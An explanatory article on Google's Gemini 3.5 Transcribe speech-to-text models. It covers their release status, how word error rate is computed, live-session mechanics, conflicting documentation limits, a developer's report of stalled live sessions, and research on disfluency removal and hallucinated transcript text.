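# Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, Google's speech-to-text model of August 2026

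## The August 2026 release and how transcription is measured

Gemini 3.5 Transcribe is a speech-to-text model that Google released on 26 August 2026 as part of its Gemini family of AI models. It converts recorded or live speech into written text, a task engineers also call automatic speech recognition. It outputs only text, so it does not reply aloud as a voice assistant does. Companies use this kind of software to caption meetings and write up phone calls, and the microphone button on a phone's keyboard uses the same technology.

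Gemini 3.5 Transcribe is the name of two models. Google's launch post, *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, lists `gemini-3.5-transcribe` for finished recordings and `gemini-3.5-transcribe-live` for live speech. Developers use both through the Gemini API, which lets their programs send audio to Google's servers and get text back.

Google called the release for developers and businesses a public preview, meaning that anyone may build with the model before the company declares it finished. Businesses get it through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, part of Google's cloud service. Consumers can use it only inside other products. At launch those were the Gemini app on macOS, in English, and Rambler, a dictation feature of the Gboard keyboard on Android, in some countries and languages. Google said its Chrome browser would follow soon.

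In the Gemini API changelog, however, Google marks both models "generally available", its term for a finished release. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), an outside log of changes to Google's documentation, shows that they already had this label, along with the word "stable", on launch day. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, the page for business customers, lists the status as Preview and adds "-preview" to both model names. For developers, though, Google's two labels, "public preview" and "generally available", contradict each other. A developer with customers to protect would do well to assume the models are still in preview.

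Press reports on the day listed more consumer products than Google's post did. McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue*, wrote that the model was also rolling out in Search Live, Gemini Live, Docs, Keep and Gmail, and Engadget's *Google says its latest Gemini transcription model can turn your ramblings* (2026) described it as coming to the same five. Google's post mentions none of them. Both articles carry same-day corrections that removed material Google had not yet announced, and The Verge reported that the company's advance briefing had also covered two other models, Gemini 3.5 Live and 3.5 Live Experimental. The five extra products may be left over from that briefing, so Google's shorter list is safer to rely on.

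### Why "3.5", and what came before

Gemini 3.5 Transcribe's version number looks out of order because Google had already released versions 3.6 and 3.7 of Flash, its line of fast general-purpose models. According to Google's changelog, 3.5 Flash came out on 19 May 2026, 3.6 Flash on 21 July and 3.7 Flash on 13 August. Transcribe followed on 26 August, and 3.8 Flash came out a week later.

Google's launch post does not explain why Transcribe is numbered 3.5, but the model card, a developer's public summary of what a model builds on and where it falls short, suggests a likely reason. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) groups the two transcription models with a speech translator, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. Google had introduced the translator in June, in *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, before Gemini 3.6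 or 3.7 existed. Google seems to have numbered Transcribe to match its family, regardless of when it was ready. It did the same with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which came out on the same day as 3.6 Flash.

According to the model card, Transcribe and the rest of the audio family build on Gemini 3 Pro, an older and larger general model, so the version number doesn't mean that Transcribe is a version of 3.5 Flash. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in preview in November 2025 and withdrew the preview in March 2026 in favour of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The version number is therefore a poor guide to transcription quality, and a comparison with Google's earlier transcription model is more useful.

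That model is Chirp 3. It belongs to a line that Google built specifically for speech recognition, whereas Transcribe descends from a general-purpose model. According to Google Cloud's *Chirp 3 Transcription*, it is available only through a separate service, the Speech-to-Text API. Google Cloud's *Speech-to-Text release notes* list a private preview in April 2025, a public preview on 29 August of that year and general availability on 13 October, ten months before Transcribe appeared.

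Chirp 3, the older model, already had many of Transcribe's listed features. It handles live and recorded audio, detects the language, and can label who said which words. Developers can also supply a custom vocabulary of names or technical terms to make the model more likely to recognise them. The headline language count is familiar too, since Google was advertising "85+ languages and locales" for Chirp 3 in August 2025. Chirp 3's feature list includes automatic punctuation and capital letters, but no editing of the speaker's words, such as removing "um" or acting on a spoken correction. McNeal wrote that Transcribe will replace Chirp 3, but Google's launch post only calls Chirp 3 the company's "previous transcription model" and sets no date for withdrawing it.

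Google says the new model has an average word error rate of 4.0% on live audio and 2.6% on recordings, as measured by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. Word error rate is roughly the number of mistakes per hundred spoken words. Google also says the model delivers settled text 70% faster than Chirp 3, recognises more than 85 languages, copes with noise, captures order numbers and postal codes accurately, and turns rambling speech into clean prose. Later sections test these claims.

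### Live speech, recordings and disfluency

File transcription is the simpler of the two jobs. A program sends a finished recording in one request and gets the text back. The model has the whole recording, so a phrase at the end of a sentence can help identify an unclear word at the start.

In live transcription, the program sends audio in small pieces while the person is still talking. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* specifies 20-millisecond pieces as standard. The program receives interim transcripts, which may change as more audio arrives, and then a final transcript, which is settled, when the speaker pauses or stops. Those interim changes are why a word sometimes turns into a different one on the screen during dictation. Google and the testers often call live transcription "streaming" and file transcription "non-streaming" or "batch".

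A live model has to transcribe with less information, which is one reason to expect more mistakes. Google's figures, 4.0% for the live model and 2.6% for the other, are consistent with this, but the models differ and the gap could have other causes. Delay also matters in live use. Artificial Analysis measures the time from the end of speech to the arrival of the final transcript, and Google's 70% figure is based on this measure.

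Both jobs are harder because people say "um", repeat themselves, abandon a phrase and start another, or correct themselves halfway. These are together called disfluency. In one recording from Artificial Analysis' test material, a caller gives an account number as "A A C, excuse me, A C C nine nine five two seven".

There are two reasonable ways to write that down. A verbatim transcript keeps every word, including the wrong letters and the apology, which a linguist studying how people speak needs. An edited transcript has only "ACC 99527", which a clerk looking up the account would much prefer. Transcribe produces verbatim transcripts by default, but it also has an editing mode that Google calls smart transcription. Google's developer guide, *Audio transcription*, describes this mode as "disfluency removal and smart formatting". The model's measured accuracy depends on which kind of transcript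 is treated as correct.

### Word error rate

The standard score for transcription is the word error rate, or WER. To compute it, a tester needs a reference transcript, a text of the recording that a person has checked. The tester then compares the model's output with the reference and counts three kinds of mistake: a substitution (one word in place of another), an insertion (a word that is not in the reference) and a deletion (a missing word). The formula is

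WER = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) ÷ words in the reference

and a lower result is better.

Artificial Analysis illustrates it with a speaker who says "the cat sat on the mat" and a model that returns "cat is on the big mat". With the two lines side by side, the mistakes are easy to see:

| Reference | the | cat | sat | on | the | – | mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | – | cat | is | on | the | big | mat |
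| Mistake | deletion | | substitution | | | insertion | |

That makes three mistakes against six reference words, so the word error rate is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%.

The gaps in the table come from how the scoring software aligns the two lines. It looks for the alignment that needs the fewest edits to turn one text into the other. That number of edits is called the Levenshtein distance, and here it is three. Both lines have six words, but comparing them by position would count five mistakes, because only "mat" is in the same place in both. With that method, one missing word at the start would make nearly every later word count as wrong.

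It is tempting to read a word error rate of 2.6% as "97.4% of the words are right". This is close, but it isn't quite what the number means, because added words count as mistakes too. In the cat example four of the six spoken words (cat, on, the, mat) came through correctly. That is 67%, not the 50% that subtraction would suggest, and the difference is the added "big". In general:

share of spoken words transcribed correctly = 100% − WER + (insertions ÷ words in the reference)

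A word error rate of 2.6% therefore means that at least 97.4% of the spoken words are right, and exactly 97.4% only if the model added no words. The rate can exceed 100%. If someone says "yes" and the model returns "yes yes yes", the one spoken word is correct, but the two added words make the word error rate 200%.

Google DeepMind's model card lists hallucinations, meaning output with no basis in the input, among the possible limitations of both transcription models. In a transcript, a hallucination could be a phrase that nobody spoke. The word error rate counts each added word as an insertion error, but the total does not separate invented words from misheard ones.

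Sometimes the error is in the reference transcript. Artificial Analysis corrected the reference transcripts of two public test sets before using them. In one of its examples, from the European Parliament, the old reference began "Mr President", but the speaker had said "Thank you Mr President". The old reference sentence has 16 words, so a perfect transcription would have been counted as having two insertions, an error rate of 12.5%. When good models differ by about a percentage point, such mistakes can change which one ranks higher.

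A published error rate is also an average. Within a test set, Artificial Analysis weights each recording by its length, so a long call counts for more than a short clip. An average of 2.6% is about one mistake in every 38 words, though a noisy recording may have many more and a clear one none.

A more serious weakness for practical use is that the measure treats every word alike. Suppose the model transcribes the ten-word sentence "the parcel for order four seven one nine is late". If its only mistake is writing "a parcel" for "the parcel", the error rate is 10%. The rate is the same if its only mistake is writing "five" for "nine", although that mistake is harmful because it sends someone looking for the wrong order. Google's launch post puts its claim about order numbers and postal codes directly after the overall error rates, but those rates cannot establish it. Testing the claim would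 require a separate count of how many such numbers the model transcribed entirely correctly.

Testers also have to decide which differences count. Before scoring, Artificial Analysis runs both texts through a program that puts everything in lower case, strips out most punctuation, treats "25" and "twenty five" as the same, and deletes "uh" and "um". This keeps a model from losing marks for writing a number in digits. But it also means the score hardly measures punctuation, capitalization or whether the model removed the "ums", which are a large part of what Google means by "polished, formatted text".

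Other disfluencies stay in the reference, so the measure penalizes a model that edits them out. If each letter and digit of the caller's account number counts as a word, the spoken phrase has 13 words. A transcript that drops "A A C, excuse me" and keeps the corrected number has five deletions, for an error rate of 38%. A verbatim transcript with one wrong digit has an error rate under 8%, although the clerk can't use the account number. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by testing for verbatim output, which it requests from models that accept written instructions. Its figures for Transcribe are therefore evidence of how accurately the model transcribes speech. A test of its editing would need a reference containing the text the speaker meant to end up with.

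## How the model handles live and recorded audio, according to Google's documents

### From microphone to final transcript

To transcribe live speech, a program opens a WebSocket connection to Google's servers and keeps it open while the person talks. Both ends of a WebSocket can send data at any time, so the program can receive text while it is still sending audio. *Live transcription with Gemini Live API*, Google's developer guide to the live version, describes the steps that follow.

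The device sends uncompressed audio. It measures the microphone's signal 16,000 times a second (16 kHz) and stores each measurement as a 16-bit number, on a single channel, which comes to 32,000 bytes a second. This rate is enough to capture frequencies up to 8 kHz, which carry most of the information in speech.

Google tells developers to send this stream in pieces of 100 milliseconds, or 1,600 measurements. Its guide also gives a range of 1,024 to 2,048 measurements, or 64 to 128 milliseconds. Longer pieces add a small delay, because a program can't send a piece until it is full. The first sound in a 100-millisecond piece is already a tenth of a second old when it leaves the device. Artificial Analysis uses shorter pieces in its tests, so its test conditions differ slightly from those Google recommends.

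While the person is still speaking, the server sends interim transcripts, which Google calls "speculative partial hypotheses". If someone says "the peer review is late", the first interim transcript might read "the pier", and the next might correct it to "the peer review" once the third word arrives. A captioning program should therefore keep overwriting the interim text on screen.

The final transcript arrives in a separate field at the next pause, and the program can store it. The model no longer changes this text, though it may still contain mistakes. If the developer has switched on smart transcription, the edited wording appears in the final transcript.

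A live session can last up to 10 minutes. Google Cloud's *Start and manage live sessions* attributes a similar limit on all Live API connections to the constraints of WebSockets. According to Google's *Session management with Live API*, in long conversations with Google's voice assistants, the server sends a warning before it closes a connection, and the program can then resume the same session over a new one. The transcription guide gives the 10-minute limit but doesn't mention resumption, so developers would have to test whether it works with Transcribe. If it doesn't, an hour-long lecture needs at least six sessions, and the program has to make sure that no words are lost between them.

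### Detecting the end of speech

The server can't send a final transcript until it has a signal that the speaker has finished. Detecting this is called voice activity detection, and it is difficult because a pause and an ending sound the same at first. If someone says "send it to" and goes quiet, they may have given up on the sentence or may be trying to remember a name. Waiting longer makes the guess more likely to be right but delays the text.

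By default, the server detects when a speaker has stopped, but Google's guide doesn't specify how long a silence it waits for. VideoSDK, whose software connects voice apps to the Live API, says Google's default is about 1.5 to 2 seconds for the conversational models and uses 0.4 seconds in its own settings. The default for Transcribe may differ.

In the second method, which Google calls hybrid, the server detects when speech starts, and software on the user's phone or computer detects when it stops. When the software detects silence, it signals to the server that the audio has ended, and the server finalises the text immediately, without waiting for its own silence period to pass. If the software misses the silence, the server's detector acts as a fallback.

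The saving is easiest to see with the delays written out:

server detection: delay = server's silence wait + network + processing

hybrid detection: delay = device's silence wait + network + processing

If the server waits for 1.5 seconds of silence and the device for only 0.4, the final transcript arrives 1.1 seconds sooner. If the device also waits 1.5 seconds, the hybrid method saves no time, because the gain comes entirely from the shorter wait. However, a device that reacts too quickly will treat the pause after "send it to" as the end of the sentence, and the model will have to finalize the first half without the audio of the second.

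Google exaggerates when it advertises the hybrid method as "zero-latency turn finalization", because the device needs time to recognise silence, and the signal and the text both have to cross the network. Google's description a few lines later, "minimal latency", is more accurate.

Letting the server detect the start of speech helps preserve a quiet first syllable, because the server adds a little of the audio from just before the moment of detection. A detector that began sending audio only after detecting a voice could cut off the first word.

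The third method is push-to-talk. The program turns off automatic detection, signals the start of speech when the user presses a button, and signals the end when the user releases it. The user can pause for as long as they like without splitting the sentence. They have to hold the button while speaking, though, and anything said before they press it is lost.

### A transcriber, not a conversation partner

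The live model only transcribes speech, although some launch coverage suggested that the new model would hold better conversations. McNeal's headline, for example, said that it would "improve real-time dialogue". Google's developer guide contrasts live transcription with a "live agent", a conversational assistant that uses the same Live API. The agent can take in video and images as well as sound, search the web, follow a developer's instructions and answer aloud.

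The confusion may come from the model card, which covers three models. Google DeepMind describes them together as suited to "tasks like dialogue and translation", and one of them, the speech translator, does talk. The card also lists "low-latency conversational agents" among the uses of the two transcription models. That is fair if Transcribe is one part of a larger system, in which it turns the caller's speech into text, a second model decides what to reply, and a third reads the reply aloud. Faster transcription would make such a conversation feel smoother.

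According to Google's launch post, besides transcribing audio, the model can pass tasks such as image generation to other Gemini models, but this feature is currently available only in Google's macOS app.

### What happens to a recording

To transcribe a recording, the program uploads the audio file to Google and receives an address for it. It then sends a request with that address and any settings, and gets back the complete transcript. Google lists 13 accepted formats, including MP3, WAV, M4A and two encodings common in telephone systems. The developer can specify the language in advance, which Google recommends for accuracy.

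When the model has the whole file, it can add two kinds of information that the live version doesn't offer. The first is speaker labelling, which tags each stretch of speech as `spk_1`, `spk_2` and so on. The tags separate the voices but don't identify them, so a person or another program has to work out, for example, that `spk_1` is the doctor and `spk_2` is the patient.

The other is word timings, the start and end of every word. In Google's sample output, a recording of "Hello world" returns this:

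| Word | Speaker | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | spk_1 | 0.100 s | 0.450 s |
| world | spk_1 | 0.500 s | 0.850 s |

A video editor can use word timings to place subtitles, and a journalist can click on a quotation to hear it. Google's guide warns that word timings "may degrade overall transcription accuracy", and Google Cloud says that they do, but neither gives a figure. An error rate measured without timings could therefore understate the errors in a subtitling program that needs them, and only a test with timings switched on would show by how much.

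Both versions of the model accept a custom vocabulary of up to 1,000 terms. A software company might include "Kubernetes", the name of a program for managing servers, which a model could otherwise write as several ordinary words. Listing a term doesn't guarantee that the model will choose it. Google says results are usually best with 100 terms or fewer and advises leaving out everyday words. It doesn't explain why shorter lists work better, but a likely reason is that each extra term is another chance for the model to write a listed word when the speaker said something similar.

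Google Cloud adds that the model follows the list more reliably when the developer also specifies the language. The live model has tighter rules in Google's product for call centres. Google Cloud's *Gemini Transcribe Live* recommends no more than 100 terms and allows at most 100 characters in each.

According to Google's documentation, the Gemini API rejects any request that combines a custom vocabulary with speaker labels or word timings. Tech Dev Notes recorded this change to the documentation on 1 September, six days after the release. Until then, Google's guide had included sample code that combined all three. Google's launch material also gave the impression that developers could use all of these features together.

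This restriction affects some of the most obvious uses. For example, a hospital that records consultations would want the transcript to spell drug names correctly and show whether the doctor or the patient said them. With the Gemini API, it has to choose one or transcribe each recording twice and merge the results, which is awkward because the two transcripts may differ in more than the drug names.

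The main features and limits of the two versions are:

| | Live speech | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Audio input | Raw 16-bit sound at 16 kHz, in pieces of about 100 ms | A file in one of 13 formats |
| Text output | Interim, then final transcripts | The complete transcript |
| Longest audio in the Gemini API | 10 minutes per session | 1 hour, or 30 minutes with speaker labels or word timings |
| Longest audio in Google Cloud's documentation | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
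| Speaker labels | No | Up to 8 speakers, experimental for 3 or more |
| Timings | For each utterance | For each word, with a warning of lower accuracy |
| Custom vocabulary | Up to 1,000 terms, best with up to 100 | The same, but in the Gemini API not with speaker labels or word timings |
| Smart transcription | Yes | Yes, but not with speaker labels or word timings |
| Automatic language detection | Yes | Yes |

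### Where Google's documents disagree

Google gives two different maximums, three and eight, for the number of speakers the model can label. Its launch post lists speaker labels "for up to three speakers" but describes support for "3+ speakers" as experimental, so a three-person conversation falls into both categories. Google DeepMind's *AI transcription*, a product page, also gives three as the maximum. The developer guide gives eight and describes the labels as experimental for three or more speakers.

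The Gemini API guide is the better source because developers build from it, and it has stayed the same. Google's *การถอดเสียงเป็นคำ*, the Thai version of the guide as it stood on 13 October, still has a maximum of eight speakers and the same caution about three or more. The guide gives no such caution for one or two speakers, which is enough for a phone call or an interview but not for most meetings.

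On 27 August, Google Cloud's documentation for business customers listed speaker labels, word timings and smart transcription as "Preview". By 8 September, it had changed all three to "Experimental", a label for less mature features. The page gives no reason for the change.

The limits on file length also differ. The Gemini API guide allows up to an hour of audio, or 30 minutes with speaker labels or word timings. Google Cloud's documentation allows 15 minutes with or without those features. Later versions of the documents don't resolve this difference either. The Cloud page gave the same figure on 27 August and 8 September, and the Gemini API guide still allowed an hour in mid-October. Google's changelog, which runs to 13 October, has no entry about Transcribe after the launch.

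Both figures may be right, because the Gemini API and Google Cloud are separate services and Google can set different limits for each. A 50-minute interview fits into one Gemini API request without speaker labels but needs two with them, and it needs four requests on Google Cloud. The model assigns speaker labels separately in each request, so the person tagged `spk_1` in the first part of a split recording could be `spk_2` in the next.

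A third disagreement is over whether custom vocabulary can be used with speaker labels. Google documented that the Gemini API rejects the combination, but a week later Google Cloud's page still had sample code that used both. The code labels the speakers in a recorded coffee order and supplies "oatmilk" and "oz" as vocabulary. Either the Cloud service works differently or nobody had updated the example. A developer could send a trial request to see whether the service accepts the combination, but would also have to check that the vocabulary affects the transcript.

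### What the model card contains

The short model card is the closest thing to a technical description of Transcribe that Google has published. Google DeepMind says that both transcription models build on Gemini 3 Pro, accept up to 96,000 tokens of input and produce up to 32,000 tokens of output. Tokens are the small units into which a model divides text or sound. In English text, a token is about three-quarters of a word.

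The output limit leaves plenty of room for an ordinary transcript. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech contains 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens. The input limit is harder to judge, because the card doesn't give the number of tokens in a second of audio. An hour-long recording would fit in one piece only if each second took no more than about 27 tokens. The time limit drops to 30 minutes when a developer asks for word timings, possibly because they add two numbers to every word, which the model may write as tokens.

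The card also gives the models' knowledge cutoff as January 2025. The models may misspell names that first appeared after that date, so the name of a company founded in 2026 is a good candidate for the custom vocabulary.

The audio card lists hallucinations and "occasional slowness or timeout issues" as known limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published nine months earlier for a general-purpose model, has almost identical wording, so Google seems to have copied a standard caution. The caution doesn't specify how often Transcribe invents words, or whether silence, music or background noise makes it more likely to. The audio card describes more specific faults in the speech translator, such as voices that change after a long pause and trouble identifying the language when a speaker has a non-native accent, but it has no comparable list for the transcription models.

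Google's two-paragraph frontier safety assessment concludes that the audio models are unlikely to reach any critical capability level. Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines these levels as thresholds for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Google evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are more capable than the audio models, and found that neither reached a threshold. It then judged that the audio models add no meaningful new abilities of these kinds.

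That reasoning is sound for this kind of danger, because a transcription model is unlikely to help anyone with a weapon. But the framework isn't designed to catch a transcriber's most likely harm, which is attributing words to someone who didn't say them. A wrong dose in a medical note or a confession attributed to the wrong speaker would not count towards any of its thresholds.

### What it leaves out about training and architecture

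The audio card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro is a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. It uses a "sparse mixture of experts", a network with many specialised parts that saves computing power by sending each token through only a few of them. Google trained it on its own chips, using web pages, code, images, video and audio, including speech. Some of the training data came from users of Google's products, subject to Google's privacy terms and the users' settings, and some was generated by AI.

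All of this describes the general model that Google started from, not how Google turned it into a transcriber. The two cards don't give the size of the transcription models, the number of hours of transcribed speech, or a breakdown of that speech by language or accent. They also don't explain how the live version differs from the one for recordings, which would help to interpret the gap between the two versions' error rates.

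In its section on training data, the audio card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card only for the speech translator, not for Transcribe. This is probably a drafting mistake, because the next section, on how Google processed the data, names all three models.

Many speech test sets are public, and a model that saw their recordings and transcripts during training could score better on them than on new audio. The cards don't give enough detail to rule this out for Transcribe, so tests on unpublished recordings are more valuable.

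### Live sessions that stop returning text

Within days of the release, the developer andrewwingert posted on Google's developer forum about a fault that none of these documents describes. According to the post, *Gemini-3.5-transcribe-live sessions stay connected but silently stop returning transcripts*, the live model sometimes stopped returning text in the middle of a session, even though the connection stayed open and the program kept sending audio. The program received no error message and no warning that the session was about to end.

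The developer was running two live sessions at once, with audio in the format and chunk size Google recommends. Sometimes one session stopped, and sometimes both did. Restarting only the affected session brought the text back immediately. According to the report, the microphone was still picking up sound, all 40 test messages sent over the network got a response, and ordinary requests to Google's servers worked.

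A forum member whom the developer addresses as Payal suggested two explanations. The program might be looking for the text in the wrong field of the server's messages, or the audio might contain only silence or test tones, which the server filters out. It is unclear from the thread whether Payal was answering for Google. The developer, andrewwingert, replied that neither explanation fitted because the program was already reading the right fields, people were speaking at the time, and the server sent no messages at all during a stall. The developer offered to share logs and asked for a session number that Google could trace. As of 1 September, nobody had answered.

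The account is detailed and believable, but it comes from one developer with one setup. The developer doesn't say how many sessions stalled or after how long, so the account isn't enough to estimate how common the problem is. A complete loss of the internet connection is an unlikely cause, since one session could fail while the other continued. The problem could instead come from Google's servers, the Google software library on the developer's computer, or the network tunnel the developer was using. The developer also noticed that some old connections hadn't closed properly after a restart, and asked whether the library might be responsible.

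Two other forum posts describe similar trouble with different models. In *Gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview started having long audio and text translation delays*, a developer using the related speech translator on Google's free plan also found that output stalled while the connection looked healthy. An older post, *Gemini Live API*, reports transcripts that got worse or stopped during long streams. The poster worked around this by periodically telling the server that speech had ended and started again. All three cases involve the Live API, so the API may be at fault rather than the transcription model, but three complaints are weak evidence for a shared cause.

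The reports give developers a reason to take precautions. A program that waits for an error message would miss this kind of failure, and a deaf person following live captions might assume that nobody was speaking. A safer program would track the time since the server's last message and start a new session if people are talking but no text arrives. It would also keep the last minute or so of audio so it could resend the missing part.

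## How smart transcription edits speech

Developers turn on smart transcription with a single setting. The model then has to infer which words the speaker would want removed or changed, instead of keeping every word. Google's developer guide lists four kinds of edit: removing disfluencies, applying spoken corrections, formatting the text and cleaning up the grammar.

### Removing disfluencies

"Um" and "uh" are safe to delete in most transcripts because they rarely add meaning. But Google's list of fillers also includes "like" and "you know", which often do. In "it cost, like, ten dollars", "like" may be a habit or may mean "about", and deleting it could turn an estimate into an exact price. The model has to use context to distinguish the two uses.

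Repeated words pose the same problem. "I had had enough" is correct English, and Bangla speakers repeat words deliberately as part of the grammar. According to *Distinguishing Repetition Disfluency from Morphological Reduplication in Bangla ASR Transcripts*, standard clean-up software wrongly deletes these repetitions. The researchers labelled 20,000 sentences by hand to help software distinguish deliberate repetitions from accidental ones. Transcribe supports Bangla, which Google lists as Bengali, but the written examples of smart transcription in Google's guide are all in English.

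### Applying spoken corrections

In Google's example, a speaker says "Let's meet on Tuesday, actually no, Wednesday at two", and the edited text is "Let's meet on Wednesday at 2:00 PM". The model has to detect that "actually no" signals a correction, then work out which earlier words it applies to. Finding those words is fairly easy here because one day of the week replaces another.

In another, harder example from Google, a speaker planning a meeting says "invite Alice and, wait no, Bob and Carol", and smart transcription returns "invite Bob and Carol". The speaker may have meant to drop Alice, which is a natural reading, or may have been about to say a different name after "and" and switched to "Bob". In the second case, all three people should be invited. The speaker's tone might show which was meant, but an assistant working from the edited text wouldn't know that the speaker had mentioned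 Alice.

In live use, a pause may trigger a final transcript before the speaker corrects a mistake. For example, if someone says "Let's meet on Tuesday", stops to check a calendar, and then says "actually no, Wednesday", the final transcript may already have the wrong day. Google's guide doesn't explain what happens to a correction that arrives this late.

*Audio MultiChallenge*, by Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, provides some evidence on how well Gemini 3 Pro, the model that Transcribe builds on, follows spoken corrections. It tested AI models on unscripted recordings of people talking to an assistant. In 117 of the conversations, the speakers changed their minds, as in "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six", and the model had to respond to the last request with all the changes applied. Another AI model marked each answer against a checklist written by people, with items such as "Includes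 oat milk" and "Excludes eggs". An answer failed if it missed any item.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed 58 of these 117 conversations (49.57%), the best result of any model in the test. This can't be used to estimate Transcribe's error rate, because the speakers were trying to cause mistakes and kept going until an earlier model failed, and many corrections referred to something said several turns before. Editing one sentence is much easier, and Google has presumably trained Transcribe for it. But the result is a reason to test spoken corrections separately.

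### Formatting and grammar

Smart transcription also lays out the text. In Google's example, a speaker says "first item review budget second item finalize timeline third item send recap", and the model produces a numbered list:

1. Review budget
2. Finalize timeline
3. Send recap

The model has turned the words "first item" into a number, as most people dictating a list would want. Google says it can also create paragraphs and bullet points, and format dates, currencies and numbers.

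Formatting can add information, though. In the example about Wednesday, the speaker said "at two" and the model wrote "2:00 PM". Most meetings at two are in the afternoon, so the guess is sensible, but it could be wrong for a nurse on a night shift or a call between time zones. Writing "at 2:00" would have been just as tidy without the guess.

The fourth operation, "grammatical cleanup", is the vaguest. Google describes it as applying "natural punctuation, sentence casing, and flow", but doesn't define "flow". In the examples, the model adds punctuation and capital letters but never corrects a grammatical mistake. A user can't tell from the guide whether it would change "we was late" to "we were late", a correction that would help in an email but make a quotation inaccurate.

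*Mind the Pause*, by Kumar, Gain and Ekbal, says that software that only removes disfluent words often leaves sentences ungrammatical or incoherent, and that researchers have turned to large language models to fix this. However, a model can change a sentence's meaning while repairing it.

### Why word error rate cannot judge the edits

Word error rate counts these edits as mistakes, as it did with the caller's account number. For Google's example about Wednesday, with the nine spoken words as the reference, the comparison looks like this:

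| Spoken | Let's | meet | on | Tuesday | actually | no | Wednesday | at | two | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Let's | meet | on | – | – | – | Wednesday | at | 2:00 | PM |
| Mistake | | | | deletion | deletion | deletion | | | | insertion |

There are four mistakes in nine words, so the word error rate is 44%, or 56% if the scoring program doesn't treat "two" and "2:00" as equal. Yet the user wanted all three deletions, and only the added "PM" is questionable. The numbered list drops "item" three times and replaces three words with numerals. That makes six mistakes in 12 words, or 50%, unless the program accepts "1" for "first".

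Changing the reference to the sentence the speaker intended, "Let's meet on Wednesday at two", only partly solves the problem. The edited version now has one mistake in six words, the added "PM", for an error rate of 17%. But a version that kept the wrong day, "Let's meet on Tuesday at two", would have the same error rate, even though it fails to apply the speaker's correction and the added "PM" is probably harmless.

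Google doesn't appear to have published any measurement of smart transcription, so the case for it rests on a handful of examples that Google chose. The accuracy figures in Google's launch post and on Google DeepMind's product page are all word error rates. The error rates from Artificial Analysis are for verbatim output. The model card has no results for the editing either. Google DeepMind says there only that it evaluated the transcription models on "a range of benchmarks" and refers readers to a separate page on methods.

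### How often language models delete too much

Researchers have measured this kind of editing in other models. In *Conversational Speech Reveals Structural Robustness Failures in SpeechLLM Backbones*, Teleki, Janjur and colleagues (2025) asked language models to remove the disfluencies from written transcripts of telephone conversations. The transcripts came from Switchboard, a collection in which people had marked every disfluent word. Because the models worked from text, mishearing couldn't affect the results. The correct answer was the original with only the marked words deleted, so any rewriting counted as an error.

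The researchers used two scores:

precision = disfluent words removed ÷ all words removed

recall = disfluent words removed ÷ all disfluent words

A model with low precision deletes words the speaker meant to keep. A model with low recall leaves too many "ums" in the text.

Google's guest list shows why both scores depend on what the speaker meant. The full sentence begins with "um, so" and has an "uh" before "invite". Smart transcription removes seven words: "um", "so", "uh", "Alice", "and", "wait" and "no". If the speaker wanted only Bob and Carol, all seven deletions are correct and precision is 100%. If Alice was still invited, "Alice" and the "and" after her name should have stayed, so precision falls to five out of seven, or 71%. Recall is 100% either way. Neither formula counts added words, so a test based on them alone would miss an invented "PM".

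Some of the models in the study left many disfluencies in place, while others deleted too many words that belonged. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two general-purpose models from OpenAI, avoided both errors reasonably well. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to delete too much. Larger models in the same family did better overall but still tended to make the same kind of error as the smaller ones. Teleki and colleagues also found that several models deleted too much when given a whole conversation and improved when given about four sentences at a time.

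The models handled abandoned and corrected phrases well but had more trouble with "uh" and "you know". Extra training on the task raised GPT-4o mini's combined score for precision and recall from the mid-70s to the mid-90s out of 100. The model then did worse on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, but Google could accept that decline in a model that only has to transcribe.

Developers can use these results to decide what to check in Transcribe, but not to predict how it will perform, because the models in the study are now old and none was a Gemini model. Still, Google DeepMind describes the Gemini 3 series, to which Transcribe belongs, as "reasoning models", so it may over-delete. Developers could also test whether length matters by sending an hour-long recording whole and then in short pieces, and comparing the edits.

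### Invented text

In 2024, *Careless Whisper*, a study by Koenecke and colleagues, made hallucinations, or invented text, a well-known problem in transcription. It examined sentences invented by Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains how this can happen. Whisper writes its transcript piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the audio and the text so far. When the audio contains little or no speech, the model can still assign a high probability to a fluent continuation of the text and write it down.

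More recent work shows that newer models invent text during real speech too. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven models (four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models) on 119 hours of English-language earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. They selected clips on which the models disagreed most. Two people listened to each clip and marked any text that didn't correspond to a sound in the recording, and a third settled disagreements. This definition counts a "thank you" that nobody said as invented text, but not a mishearing such as "pier" for "peer".

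The best model produced invented text for 21.4% of the final 3,611 clips, and the worst for 43.8%. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult clips, so these aren't everyday rates. Many of the inventions were short, common phrases such as "okay" and "thank you". But GPT-4o mini, which the researchers used to grade the inventions, rated more than a quarter as seriously distorting the meaning, even for the three models with the mildest inventions.

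Barański and colleagues also found invented text in some transcripts with a word error rate of only 6.25%, or one mistake in 16 words. A transcript with a low error rate can therefore still contain invented text.

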